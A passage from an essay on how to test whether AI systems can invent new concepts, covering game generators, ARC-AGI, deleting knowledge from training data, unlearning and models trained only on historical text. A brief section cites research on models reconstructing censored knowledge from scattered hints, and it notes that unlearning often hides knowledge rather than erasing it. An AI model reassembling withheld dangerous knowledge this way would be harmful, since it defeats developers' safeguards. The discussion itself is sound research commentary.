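His argument uses a function S(*g*), the length of the shortest description of the best strategy for a game *g*. Suppose the players build a string one letter at a time, and the only winning string is "ab" written ten times. The best strategy is then "write 'ab' ten times", so S(*g*) is in effect the length of the shortest description of that string. This length is called the string's Kolmogorov complexity, and mathematicians have proved that no program can compute it for every string. A program that could compute S for every game could also compute Kolmogorov complexity, so no such program exists.

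Lunt says he is not a mathematician and that the argument is probably wrong. The main step is sound, but the game needs a small repair. An opponent could spoil the string by adding a wrong letter, so the opponent must have nothing to do. The larger problem is that S does not measure what he wanted to know. For any finite game, "look at every possible continuation and choose the best move" describes a perfect strategy and is barely longer than the rules, so even chess is shallow by this measure. People find chess deep because that strategy would take impossibly long to carry out, and nobody knows a short strategy that also runs quickly.

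Depth in this sense depends on a time limit, which removes the mathematical barrier to computing it. For a finite game, a program could in principle test every short strategy, allowing each a fixed time per move, and find the shortest one that plays perfectly. This would take far too long for any interesting game, so designers still need estimates, but nothing in the theory of computation rules those out.

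A designer also doesn't need to measure every game. No program can determine for every other program whether it will eventually stop, but anyone can run a thousand programs for a minute and keep the ones that have stopped by then. Similarly, a generator of games can discard any games it can't measure reliably, even if some of them are good.

Self-play is a useful way to estimate whether a game has anything to learn, and gg-bench's filter used a simple form of it. If later copies of a program keep beating earlier ones, there is something to learn. If the copy saved after 100,000 practice games can't beat the one saved after 1,000, the game is probably trivial or the program can't learn it.

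Estimates can cover fun as well as depth. In *Generation and Evaluation in the Human Invention Process*, Collins, Todd and colleagues (2025) had a program that imitates a beginner play games, including about 1,000 random ones. They combined estimates of each game's balance, challenge and length into one score for how much fun it would be. Asking a language model to rate the games would be easier but less dependable. In *Evaluating Language Models' Evaluations of Games* (Collins et al., 2026), models that reason before answering came closer to human judgements than other models did, but their ratings of fun were uneven.

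However, Collins and colleagues drew their random games from a formal language that already contains boards, turns and winning patterns. Without such a language, playable games are so rare that a generator would produce mostly gibberish like Lunt's, and a filter would reject practically everything. A designer might get further from familiar games by generating short programs in a general-purpose programming language, which would at least guarantee short rules, and then running the self-play filter on a very large number of them.

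Lunt concludes more broadly that a test of deep thinking takes deep thinking to create. Go is a counterexample. Its rules fit on a page and a program can count the score, yet AlphaGo Zero found moves that no professional had known. Setting a hard problem and marking the answers can be much easier than solving it. Lunt's conclusion is more plausible if the problem must also require a new concept, because a self-play filter can show that players have something to learn from a game, but not whether they could have learned it from chess.

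### Estimating how far away a game is

The most obvious way to estimate the distance between games is to compare their rules. *Games of Knightian Uncertainty as AGI testbeds* (Samothrakis, Soemers and Machlanski, 2024) proposes training a system on one game and testing it on games near to it and far from it. For a system trained on chess, the near tests would include Chess960, which shuffles the pieces' starting places, and versions with other boards or new pieces. The far tests would be poker and backgammon. For a system trained on poker, Omaha would be near and Go far. The system would have only five to ten demonstration games and no simulator to search with.

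They would also let the rules change without warning mid-game. A rook might start moving like a bishop, or a backgammon player who has never seen checkers might have to continue under its rules with the remaining pieces. The paper takes its title from the economists' term for situations where nobody has a basis for calculating a probability.

These distances make sense for a program trained only on chess. A language model has also read about poker and backgammon, so both would be close to what it knows. A general method can shorten the distance too, because odd rules make little difference to a program that can simulate a game and look ahead. In *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models*, Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026) had language models evolve programs that search through possible moves. These programs did well against 15 established search methods,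 including on unseen games designed by people or generated by a computer.

Similar rules can also require very different play. In the version of noughts and crosses where three in a row loses, only one word of the rules has changed, but a good player has to avoid what they used to aim for. Conversely, a game may look new and be an old one in disguise. Suppose two players take turns choosing numbers from 1 to 9, and the first to hold three numbers that add up to 15 wins. This is noughts and crosses again. Place the numbers in a magic square, where every row, column and diagonal adds up to 15:

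| | | |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 6 |
| 9 | 5 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 8 |

The eight lines of the square are the only sets of three numbers that add up to 15, so choosing a number is the same as marking a cell.

Description length offers a more exact measure. The tester asks how much they would have to write to specify the new game for someone who already has a library of known games. "Chess, but the rooks move like bishops" is very short, whereas *Baba Is You* would need several paragraphs. If a statistical model of the library gives the new game's code a probability *p*, the length in bits is:

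distance = −log<sub>2</sub> *p*

A game with a probability of one in a thousand is about 10 bits away, and one with a probability of one in a million is about 20. Collins and colleagues similarly translated games into code and used a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, to calculate the code's probability after the model was given other games. The games people had invented were about as probable as the random ones, so this measure did not capture the difference between them.

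Collins and colleagues also built a restricted version of their game language that covers only what appears in 121 known games, and checked whether each new game could be written in it. A game won by four in a row horizontally or vertically, or by five diagonally, can be written in it and so counts as close, but a game won by making a 2×2 square can't. ARC-AGI-3 compared the length of solutions instead of rules, which should detect disguised games like the number game, since one program would solve both versions.

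The third measure is how much practice earlier training saves. Suppose a program needs 10,000 practice games to reach a certain standard at a new game if it starts from scratch, and an identical program that has already trained on known games needs 2,500. Then:

savings = 1 − 2,500 / 10,000 = 75%

High savings mean that the new game is close to the old ones. Savings near zero mean that earlier training didn't help, and negative savings mean that it hindered the player. The measure depends on how much earlier training helps the player, not on how similar the rules look.

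A high figure can mislead, because the program may have learned only how to read the board and press the right keys. Training a third program on unrelated games with the same screen and controls could test this. If that program then needs 8,000 practice games, familiarity with the screen and controls explains only 2,000 of the 7,500 games saved. The other 5,500 come from something more specific to the known games, presumably their concepts.

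The measure works for small programs but not for a commercial language model, because there is no untrained version of the model that can read the rules. In Lehmann's study, a small neural network that learned from the visible levels solved at most 11% of episodes on the hidden ones. The same network solved 56% when the best language model set its internal numbers directly, without any training. The gap is suggestive, but it does not measure savings, because the language model had read the game's code and the learning network had not.

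A system's output can reveal what it borrowed if it repeats an unusual mistake from earlier work. In the interview quoted in *Jeremy Howard is bearish on LLMs*, Howard discusses a C compiler (a program that translates code written in the language C) that Claude wrote in another language, Rust. Anthropic said Claude made it without access to existing compiler code. Howard says that it nevertheless copied a design choice from LLVM, a widely used compiler project whose creator, Chris Lattner, now considers that choice a mistake and knows of no one else who made it. This kind of check is only possible once the system has produced something, and finding no shared mistakes is weak evidence that nothing was copied.

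No single measure is reliable enough to certify that a game is far from known ones, but a tester could still learn a lot by trying a series of increasingly distant games and seeing where the scores begin to fall. The steps between games can be small. A commenter in the same discussion mentions that Melanie Mitchell and her collaborators exposed weaknesses in language models by altering the alphabet in letter-string puzzles. If a model continues "a b c" correctly but fails when testers announce a new order for the letters, it was relying more on the familiar alphabet than on the idea of a sequence.

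### People depend on familiar ideas too

The evidence suggests that people mostly rely on familiar ideas when they play or invent games, so it may be unfair to demand that machines do without them.

Collins and colleagues analysed 484 games, each invented by a different person. The participants first read descriptions of eleven games played on a grid, including noughts and crosses and a game in which the second player may move twice. Without playing the games, they rated how fun or fair each would be, and then made up a new game that they would enjoy.

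About 92% of the games participants invented used a square board, like chess, Go and noughts and crosses. Of the participants who had seen a game in which a player places two pieces in one turn, 18% invented a game with extra moves, compared with 3% of those who had not. Of those who had seen a game in which completing a line loses, 7% used the idea, compared with one of the 188 others. Nineteen people submitted the same game, five in a row on a 10×10 board, although only two of them had just seen it.

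In 4.8% of the invented games, players had to form a shape, such as an L or a plus sign, even though every game the participants had seen was about making a line. Participants who took longer tended to invent games that were less like the ones they had seen. Their games also scored higher for fun than random ones, so the participants were doing more than combining parts at random.

The participants' pay did not depend on how good the game was, they could submit it after a minute, and nobody had asked them to be original. The study therefore provides little evidence about what a determined designer can do, but it supports Lunt's account of where designers start.

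Playing also depends on familiar ideas. In an experiment published in 2018, Rachit Dubey and colleagues had people play a simple video game and altered versions that hid visual information players normally use to guess what things are and do. A ladder, for example, no longer looked like something to climb. Hiding some of this information raised the time needed to finish from about two minutes to more than 20. Players relied most on very general expectations, such as that distinct objects matter and that things that look alike behave alike.

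By the savings measure, familiar appearances had cut the time players needed by at least 90%. People who win an unfamiliar game within minutes are therefore also drawing heavily on what they know, and a test that gave a model no familiar ideas would hold it to a standard that people don't meet. Anyone taking such a test would need a long stretch of trial and error, as the players of the altered versions did.

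### New puzzles in a known format

The first two ARC tests show what happens when every item is new but the format stays the same. François Chollet created the original, now called ARC-AGI-1, in 2019. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes its puzzles. Each puzzle usually shows about three pairs of coloured grids, and a hidden rule turns the first grid in each pair into the second. The solver then gets another grid and has two attempts to produce its partner. The rule might be to complete a symmetrical pattern or to extend a line until it hits something. Every puzzle has a different rule, and the puzzles used for official scores are not public. Two people who took the private set of ARC-AGI-1 scored 97% and 98%.

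Language models did badly on ARC-AGI-1 at first, with GPT-4o scoring about 5% in 2024. In December of that year, a preview of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with much more computing power. OpenAI had trained this version on most of the public practice puzzles. ARC-AGI-2 followed in early 2025 with the same format but more complicated rules. Reasoning models scored below 10% on it, so knowing the format was not enough to solve harder puzzles.

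That lead did not last long either. ARC Prize (2025) listed Claude Opus 4.5 at 37.6% by the end of the year. The company Poetiq reached 54%, at about $30 per puzzle, with software that made Gemini 3 Pro repeatedly check and improve its answers. In February 2026, Google announced a score of 84.6% for a new version of Gemini 3 Deep Think.

ARC Prize had by then found signs that models had learned the format. Models receive the puzzles as grids of numbers, with instructions that never mention colours. But in its written reasoning, Gemini 3 Deep Think called 3 green and 6 magenta, the colours those numbers stand for in ARC. It must have been trained on ARC puzzles and identified this one from its layout. ARC Prize believes this kind of knowledge helped models solve the tests, but it could not determine how much, or whether the companies had trained for the tests on purpose.

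ARC Prize calls this "overfitting on knowledge". The training experiments with MuSR showed that practice on some items can help a model with similar ones it has never seen. Competitors have openly used this effect. The winner of the 2025 contest, which scored 24% on the private puzzles, trained its system on many artificial puzzles.

A system can solve some puzzles without practising on others. Chollet and colleagues report on CompressARC, a tiny network by Isaac Liao that starts from random settings and trains only on the puzzle it has to solve, searching for the shortest description of it. It solved 20% of an ARC-AGI-1 test set but only 4% of ARC-AGI-2. Liao built some helpful structure into the network, but it could not have reused a rule from another puzzle because it had not trained on any. Large models' prior knowledge probably matters most on the harder puzzles, where this approach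 mostly fails.

Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 77.1% on ARC-AGI-2 in February 2026 but 0.37% on ARC-AGI-3 in March. The unfamiliar format explains only part of the drop, because the new test also required exploration and memory, and its scoring penalized every wasted move. Still, the first score was a poor guide to how well the model handled new tasks in general. The second was a poor guide to how quickly models would improve, since GPT-6 Astra nearly completed ARC-AGI-3 within six months.

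### Most discoveries are short steps too

It may not matter much if every new game is close to known ones, because most discoveries are also close to what was already known. One commenter on *Jeremy Howard is bearish on LLMs* argues that people, too, are bad at thinking far outside what they have learned, and that this is why several groups often solve an old problem at almost the same time.

Suppose a problem takes five ideas to solve and only three of them exist. A solver has to notice that those three are relevant, see how they fit together and invent the other two, which is so hard that the problem may stay open for decades. After other people publish the fourth and fifth ideas, anyone who spots all five can put them together, and several groups do. The commenter thinks models already know more of the published ideas than any person, but are worse at combining them and worse still at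 inventing a missing one.

If this is right, success at nearby games is evidence of an ability that accounts for much of ordinary research. Howard partly agrees, saying that Boden might be shocked at how far combination can go when the system combines everything people have written.

His experience as a programmer suggests a limit, however. When he asks a model to design something that people have not designed many times before, it gives him something superficially similar to a common design, which is often a disaster because he was trying to avoid that design. A small departure from known work can be harder than a large one if it is close to something very familiar. The models that mistook unfamiliar ARC-AGI-3 games for Tetris or Breakout made the same sort of error.

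The length of a step is also a poor guide to whether it contains a new concept. A contribution to *Thane Ruthenis's Shortform*, an online discussion, points out that a conceptually new insight need not be large. Treating zero as a number, for instance, added only one item to the list of numbers, but it was a new idea. A system might therefore take thousands of useful short steps without taking one of this kind.

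Another commenter in the discussion about Howard points out that people went from the world of 30,000 BC to microchips without any outside help, though nothing anyone knew at the start pointed to microchips. They got there in steps, each building on the last. A single new game, however strange, tests only one step. Testing a longer series of steps would require a system to keep what it discovers and use it again, and models showed little sign of doing this when Epoch AI gave them thirty attempts at the same board game.

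Short steps from known games would be good evidence of creativity if the tester knew that the system had to supply the missing idea itself. But when the test is a new game and the system is a model trained on much of the internet, nobody can be sure that idea wasn't in its training data.

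## Withholding a field of knowledge from training

The most direct way to make sure that a concept isn't in a model's training data is to remove every text about it. A tester could then train a model on the rest and see whether it forms the concept for itself. The concept would be new to the model but not to history, so forming it would be P-creative in Boden's sense. Its value would not be in doubt, because scientists have long used it. If the deletion worked, the tester could also rule out that the model had borrowed the insight.

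### Deleting angular momentum

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen described a test of this kind in the comments under one of his essays. He would delete everything about angular momentum, which measures how much rotational motion something has. Texts about ordinary momentum (mass times velocity) and about rotation could stay. The tester would then show the trained model some examples, give it time to think, and ask it questions about angular momentum.

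Suppose a ball of 1 kg slides in a circle on a smooth table, held by a string that runs through a hole in the middle. The circle has a radius of 2 metres and the ball moves at 3 metres per second. If someone pulls the string from below until the radius is 1 metre, the ball speeds up to 6 metres per second. Its momentum has doubled from 3 to 6 while the radius has halved, so radius times momentum is 6 both times. This product is the ball's angular momentum, and it stays the same because the string pulls only towards the centre. Physicists write the general rule as

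**L** = **r** × **p**

Here **r** is the position measured from the centre, **p** is the momentum, and × is the cross product. The cross product turns two arrows into a third at right angles to both. This quantity explains why skaters spin faster when they pull in their arms and why a planet speeds up as it nears the Sun. A model that had never read about angular momentum would have to notice that these cases have something in common and work out what it is.

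Benson-Tilsen's easy concept, "red and smaller than a microwave", would be a much weaker test. He guesses that if a tester gave a language model a list of things that fit this description and a list of things that don't, the model would find the rule, sort new items correctly, and infer that anything on the first list is red. Angular momentum is harder to find because there are endless ways to combine position and momentum, and very few produce a quantity that stays constant.

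### Where a concept ends

A commenter later challenged the example, saying they would be surprised if a near-future reasoning model trained without any mention of angular momentum could not pass. They expected that a model given several problems to which the concept applies would identify **r** × **p** as a recurring quantity. Further problems might lead it to sums and integrals of that quantity, until it could answer questions about angular momentum in general. Benson-Tilsen replied that this would not surprise him much, and called his own example underspecified and confused.

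Benson-Tilsen's main doubt is about what to delete. Texts about angular momentum have to be removed, and presumably so does every later idea that depends on it. The cross product is a harder case, because people had worked on angular momentum in great detail well before anyone developed the cross product explicitly. Leaving it in gives the model a convenient tool that the discoverers lacked. But if it is removed, it is unclear whether one should still expect the model to find angular momentum, or what a failure would mean. Benson-Tilsen now thinks that most concepts are like this, with their parts and uses spread across intellectual history.

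Any deletion test risks removing too little or too much. A filter that removed the phrase "angular momentum" would miss "moment of momentum", an older name for it. It would also miss Kepler's law that a line from the Sun to a planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times, which expresses the conservation of angular momentum in geometrical form. A thorough filter would have to remove the spin of electrons, and with it a good deal of chemistry, so the model might fail the test because it was bad at science in general.

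A pass therefore shows only that the model can work out the missing knowledge from the training data that remains, and how difficult that is depends on what the tester removed. A tester could train several models, removing a little more each time, and see when they start to fail. Benson-Tilsen expected even one such training run to be very expensive.

### Connecting the dots

Even a careful deletion leaves traces. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), Johannes Treutlein and colleagues studied what a model can do with them. They were interested in safety, because a model might piece together dangerous knowledge from hints scattered across many documents even if a developer had censored that knowledge from the training data.

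In one experiment, researchers further trained a language model on documents that gave only the distances between an unnamed city and known cities. For example, the documents might put the city about 880 km from Berlin, 1,050 km from Madrid and 1,100 km from Rome. Each distance places the city on a circle around a known city, and the three circles meet near Paris. After training, the model could name the city as Paris and use this to answer other questions about it, without seeing the documents again or writing out any reasoning. In the same study, other models learned from single coin flips whether a coin was biased. The model that worked out the code of an unnamed function was also from this study. The method was unreliable, particularly when small models had to infer something complex.

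Abram Demski, in his debate with Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, cited these results as some evidence that language models are a little creative. Benson-Tilsen objected that the model already had the concept of Paris and only learned a new label for it, which he considered the easy part of learning, like picking up the word "chair" after forming the concept. Demski answered that this felt like a "god-of-the-gaps" argument, in which people keep shifting their case to whatever nobody has explained yet. Sceptics who focus on what models have not done so far may mistake a temporary gap for a fundamental one.

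Benson-Tilsen is right about Paris, and his point also applies to biased coins and simple functions, because a language model has read about all of these. But Demski's complaint about method is fair, because a sceptic should say beforehand what would count as evidence. A deletion test could satisfy both of them. Before training, the tester would choose a concept and give the model no chance to learn it from its training data. For example, a model trained without angular momentum could be given scattered measurements of orbits and spinning wheels.

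In a later experiment, Sendhil Mullainathan of MIT and colleagues gave a model many simulated planetary systems that all obeyed Newton's law of gravity. The model produced a different law for each system, and every one was wrong. This account comes from Zhang (2026), *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*, a Chinese newspaper article based on a report in *Nature*.

### Making a trained model forget

Starting from a finished model would be much cheaper. The simplest approach is to tell it to behave as if it had stopped learning at an earlier date. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) warns that this does not reliably remove later knowledge, especially when that knowledge is only causally connected to the question. A model told to answer as if it were 1913 might never mention the First World War, yet its knowledge of the war could still influence a forecast about shipping.

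Yang (2025), in *Unlearning as Ablation*, proposes a test that uses unlearning, a group of techniques for making a trained model lose particular knowledge. Researchers developed them mainly for privacy, copyright and safety. The tester would pick a result, such as a theorem, and list what Yang calls its forget-closure, which includes every statement and proof of the result, every paraphrase, the intermediate steps that lead to it, and indirect chains of reasoning from which a model could reconstruct it. The tester would make the model unlearn all of this, then ask it to derive the result again using only some permitted axioms and tools.

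Yang suggests starting with problems whose answers a program can check. One of his examples is the Knuth–Morris–Pratt algorithm, which finds a word in a long text quickly, without going back over letters it has already read. The model would have to write a program that passes hidden tests and runs fast enough. The tester would also check that the model had kept its unrelated abilities.

Yang's proposal has not been tested in experiments, and it depends on techniques that don't yet work well. Yang cites evidence that unlearning often hides knowledge without erasing it, and that a little further training or the right prompt can bring it back, so a model that passed might have remembered the theorem. It is also unclear how much the forget-closure should include. Every theorem follows from the axioms, so a list of everything that leads to the theorem would include the axioms. Yang exempts these,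 but the tester still has to decide which intermediate steps the model may keep, and that choice largely determines how hard the test is.

Some researchers propose tests that leave the model's knowledge intact. *AInstein*, by Mishra, Sahu and colleagues, turns landmark discoveries into puzzles without the technical terms of their field. The model keeps its full abilities, but it may recognise the original discovery, as a player may recognise noughts and crosses in the game of choosing numbers that add up to 15. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, suggested in 2025 that testers use a discovery so recent that it should not be in the model's training data, and see whether the model starts asking the right questions. However, most of the ideas behind a recent discovery are probably already in print, and the test stops working once newer models have been trained on the answer.

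### The Einstein Test

A tester can also train a model only on texts written before a certain year and ask it for a later discovery. The tester then doesn't have to decide whether to keep related ideas such as the cross product. The model gets whatever the discoverer's contemporaries had, including any half-formed versions of the discovery.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, popularized this test. According to Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*, he said in February 2026 that he would train a system on knowledge up to 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. He would consider a system that succeeded to be artificial general intelligence.

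A 1911 cutoff makes the test easier than it sounds, because the model could start with several of general relativity's central ideas. Einstein had published special relativity in 1905 and, in 1907, the principle that an observer cannot tell gravity from acceleration within a small region. In 1911 he used that principle to predict that gravity bends light. Finding the final equations would still be an extraordinary achievement. It would be better evidence of creativity than of generality, since a system that derived general relativity might be very poor at other work.

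In May 2026, five researchers, including the computer scientists David Harel and Peter Stone, published a more detailed proposal called the Einstein Test. Its retrospective form has four stages:

1. The developers submit their system's design and training procedure to the testers.
2. A committee of experts picks a historical breakthrough that the developers don't know about in advance. It assembles all the knowledge available up to that point, and the system may learn from nothing else.
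3. The testers describe the problems that scientists of the time were facing.
4. Experts act as the system's research assistants. If it asks for an experiment that was possible at the time, they supply the result. If the experiment was not possible, the system may design its own, and the experts have to carry it out.

The run ends when the system says it has succeeded, insists on a wrong answer, or gives up. The system passes if its theory is formally equivalent to the historical one, or better than it. In the prospective form, the system would receive everything people know today and have to make a new breakthrough in a chosen field.

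Keeping the choice of breakthrough secret is a good feature, because developers can't tailor hints to it if they don't know whether the test will be about relativity or evolution. The experiments matter too, because reading alone would leave out much of science. The proposers don't specify how long a run may last, how to choose the experts, or how many breakthroughs a system must reproduce to pass.

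They also warn testers against a "guiding hand", a description of the problem that draws attention to facts whose importance became clear only later. This is hard to avoid. In one of their own examples, the tester asks the system to explain time dilation, the slowing of moving clocks. Nobody had measured time dilation in 1905, and it is one of the main conclusions of special relativity, so the question gives away a large part of the answer.

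### A model that stops at 1900

Michael Hla, an independent AI researcher, tried a small version of the test. He trained a language model on text from before 1900 to see whether it would come up with quantum mechanics and relativity. He called the project Machina Mirabilis and the model GPT-1900.

One of Hla's model cards, *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, describes a version with 3.29 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Hla started from a base model trained on old text, then trained it on five passes through a collection of pre-1900 physics texts that he had filtered for anachronisms. He then trained it to follow instructions and applied what he calls "discovery RL" (reinforcement learning, or training by reward). According to the card, his standard base model, trained on 22 billion tokens (words and pieces of words), "includes some post-1900 data". A result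 from Hla's project therefore means little unless one knows which base model it came from.

As Zhang reports, Hla gave the model descriptions of phenomena that physicists could already observe, such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. Einstein explained it in 1905 by proposing that light arrives in packets of energy. The model once suggested that light breaks up into a large number of independent pulses, which is close to Einstein's idea. But such answers were rare and led to nothing further. The model usually failed, mainly imitating the language of old physics books without grasping how the phenomena were related.

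Another reason the answer about pulses is weak evidence of a discovery is that the model may have been repeating an old idea. Newton thought that light consists of particles, and nineteenth-century books discussed his theory at length, mostly to reject it. To show that it had found the new idea, the model would have needed to explain why brighter light releases more electrons but does not give each one more energy.

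Hla also trained a sister model, *GPT-1905*, on about 40 billion tokens from before 1905. Its training text covers Max Planck's early work, which introduced the idea that matter emits and absorbs energy in fixed portions, but not special relativity or the photon. If both models were given the same questions and only GPT-1905 answered them well, this would suggest that Planck's idea made the difference. But GPT-1905 was also trained on more text, which could explain the better answers instead.

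### When the prompt contains the discovery

For general relativity, Hla supplied an even larger hint, Einstein's thought experiment about a lift. A person in a closed lift accelerating through empty space feels pressed to the floor and cannot tell whether they are accelerating or standing on Earth. Einstein published this principle in 1907 and built his theory on it.

Tom Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, argues that this was the creative part. Zahavy, who works at Google DeepMind, starts from a sketch Einstein drew in a letter, in which an intuitive jump leads from experience to axioms and logic leads from the axioms to predictions. Zahavy thinks a language model could plausibly handle the logic if someone gave it Einstein's assumptions, but calls it "structurally incapable" of the jump.

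His reason is that the data gave little cause to look for a new theory. The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might* explains that measurements had confirmed Newton's physics with great precision. The known exception was a tiny shift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had blamed on an undiscovered planet called Vulcan. A system that learns by reducing its prediction errors would have had almost no error to reduce, and Zahavy expects it would also have explained the shift with an undiscovered planet.

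If Zahavy is right about which part was difficult, a prompt that contains the lift leaves the model only the part he already thinks it can do. His broader conclusion is less convincing. Einstein did have a problem to work on, because in Newton's theory gravity acts instantly at any distance, while special relativity allows nothing to travel faster than light. A language model trained on both theories might notice this conflict without any new measurements.

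Mentioning the photoelectric effect in the prompt is a subtler hint. Many things puzzled physicists in 1900, and most of them did not lead to a new theory of light. If the prompt gives only the observation that turned out to matter, the model doesn't have to work out which one is important. A fairer prompt would mix that observation with twenty others that looked just as odd at the time, and ask the model which deserved a new theory.

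### Too little old text

Other groups have trained models on historical text, mostly for purposes other than reproducing discoveries. Mr. Chatterbox was trained on 28,035 Victorian books, containing about 2.9 billion tokens (Willison, 2026, *Mr. Chatterbox is a (weak) Victorian-era ethically trained model*). TimeCapsuleLLM is a student's hobby project based on London texts from 1800 to 1875 (Popular Science, *This AI thinks it’s the 1800s*). TypewriterLM was trained on 54 billion tokens (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026, *A Language Model from 1913*). The largest of these models, talkie, was trained on 260 billion tokens from before 1931 (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026, *Introducing talkie*).

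Luo and colleagues compared all five. They asked each model about historical events from before its cutoff, and counted an answer as correct if it gave the right year and some accurate information. They also gave the models multiple-choice grade-school science questions, mostly with four options, so guessing would score about 25%.

| Model | Cutoff | Parameters | Earlier events recalled | School science (easier set) |
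|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1875 | 1.2 billion | 0.0% | 30.3% |
| Mr. Chatterbox | 1899 | 0.34 billion | 0.2% | 33.9% |
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.29 billion | 5.6% | 36.7% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.24 billion | 6.2% | 43.3% |
| talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 34.5% | 55.8% |

The recall figures are for versions trained to answer questions, and the science figures are for base models. For comparison, Qwen3-4B, a small modern model, scored 77.4% on the science questions.

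GPT-1900 scored not far above chance on questions written for schoolchildren. Its failure to discover quantum mechanics is therefore almost no evidence about whether language models can make discoveries. The benchmark exaggerates the weakness a little because it uses modern English. When Luo and colleagues rewrote a test of common sense in an older style, GPT-1900's accuracy rose from 32.3% to 36.0%, while Qwen3-4B's fell from 66.2% to 54.0%.

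The quality of the text is also a problem. All the old text had to come from scans, and scanning software makes many mistakes. Levine and colleagues found that, for the same amount of computing, a model trained on ordinary scans achieved only 30% of the performance of one trained on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to 70%. They estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT of 2022. Such a model would still be far weaker than those of late 2026.

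The available text is also a poor match for what a physicist of the time would have read. The five models in the table learned almost entirely from English, but Einstein and many of the physicists he was answering wrote in German. The only collection of scientific papers that Luo and colleagues list separately is from the Royal Society. It makes up 0.13% of TypewriterLM's training data, though many of the books are also about science.

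A control experiment would make failures easier to interpret. Levine and colleagues built a "modern twin" of talkie, with the same design and amount of computing but trained on web pages. A tester could ask the twin to explain general relativity and use it to solve a simple problem. If the twin can't do this even with the theory in its training data, talkie's failure to invent the theory isn't informative about its creativity.

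### Text from the future

Leaks in the training data would make a success hard to interpret as well. Leaks are hard to prevent even in historical models, which Levine and colleagues call "contamination-free by construction". The researchers used a filter to remove anachronistic documents, but an earlier version of their model, talkie, still learned about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and his New Deal laws, and the current one learned some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

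Text from after the cutoff date gets into the training data in several ways. Libraries record wrong dates, and editors add introductions and footnotes to old books. TimeCapsuleLLM sometimes writes "Digitized by Google", a notice that Google adds to its scans. Luo and colleagues traced two of TypewriterLM's leaks, the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, to serial publications that the library had dated by their first volume. Modern AI models make fewer scanning errors, but Levine and colleagues found that they sometimes insert modern facts into the text.

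Withheld knowledge can also reach a model when it is trained to hold a conversation. Levine and colleagues used Claude to judge talkie's answers, and after this training the earlier version gave answers in numbered lists, like those in web articles. According to Luo and colleagues, Hla trained GPT-1900 on answers that modern models had written freely. For TypewriterLM, Luo and colleagues allowed only answers made of words from an old source passage, plus a short list of words like "the". Training rewards from a judge with knowledge of modern physics may also steer a model towards the modern answer, even if the judge never states it.

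Researchers look for leaks by measuring how much a text surprises a model. For a description of an event, they calculate

surprise = −log<sub>2</sub> *P* / *b*

where *P* is the probability the model gives to the text and *b* is its length in bytes, roughly the number of letters. If a model gives a description of 80 letters a probability of 2<sup>−80</sup>, the surprise is 1 bit per byte. At 2<sup>−120</sup> it is 1.5. Luo and colleagues found that historical models' surprise rises around their cutoff dates, whereas a modern model's stays almost flat.

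This is weaker evidence than it looks. *Lüshi-1840* (2026), which describes a model of classical Chinese with a cutoff of 1840, applied a similar measure to histories covering the years before and after that date. Surprise rose for this model, but it also rose for other models of older text with no such cutoff, including one trained on a collection that contained the work used in the test.

Asking about specific events is a more direct test of leakage. Under a lenient standard that ignored the year, talkie correctly described 53.3% of the events from before its cutoff and 0.9% of those from after it. The second figure probably understates the leakage, because talkie also missed nearly half of the earlier events. If it recalls leaked events at the same rate as earlier ones, about 1.7% of the later events are in its training data (0.9 / 0.533). The same calculation gives about 3% for one version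 of TypewriterLM. These estimates are rough because some correct answers may be lucky guesses and leaked events may be harder to recall.

In a test of discovery, the content of leaked texts matters much more than their number. A model that knows about Czechoslovakia can still take a fair test on relativity, but a single popular lecture on Einstein from 1920, filed under the wrong year, could ruin the test. Testers should therefore search the training data for the target discovery itself, including descriptions that don't name it.

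### Smaller steps beyond the cutoff

Historical models may be more useful for testing for discoveries smaller than general relativity. Levine and colleagues suggest testing whether they can come up with inventions that date from soon after their training cutoff, such as Igor Sikorsky's helicopter patent of 1935, Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers, and the 1942 patent for xerography, the process behind photocopiers. These targets differ in difficulty, and a model might produce part of one. With enough of them, a tester could see how success changes with model size.

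Levine and colleagues tried something similar with computer programming, a field that didn't exist in 1930. They showed models trained on text from before 1931 a few short Python programs and asked for new ones, allowing a hundred attempts per problem. The models did far worse than matching models trained on modern text, but improved slowly with size. All their correct programs were either a single simple line or a small change to one of the examples. In the best case, the model was shown a program that encodes a message by moving every letter five places along the alphabet, and was asked for one that decodes it. It copied the program and changed a plus sign to a minus.

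The change is only one character long, and luck may have helped over a hundred attempts. But talkie had probably not been trained on any Python, and the correct program suggests that it could apply the idea of undoing an operation in a notation that was new to it. This ability is more modest than the one Benson-Tilsen had in mind, because both ciphers and the idea of undoing an operation were known in 1930. Still, this is one of the few results on a new task where the tester knows roughly what was in the model's training data.

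## Discovering invented laws of nature

A tester can invent a world whose laws have never held anywhere, instead of deleting real knowledge. The system runs experiments in a simulation of this world and proposes a theory, which the tester compares with the laws written into the simulation. A correct theory is new to everyone except the tester. Within the test, a theory has value if it states the laws correctly or predicts the results of new experiments.

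This method avoids most of the problems with historical models. A newly invented law can't leak into the training data through a misdated book, so the tester can use the strongest models available instead of ones that struggle with school science. The simulation can run any experiment it has instruments for. The tester can also make the laws gradually harder and repeat the test with hundreds of them, whereas general relativity provides only one pass-or-fail test. But the tester still can't control which concepts the model already has, and it is easy to write a new law using only familiar concepts.

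### Guessing a rule about numbers

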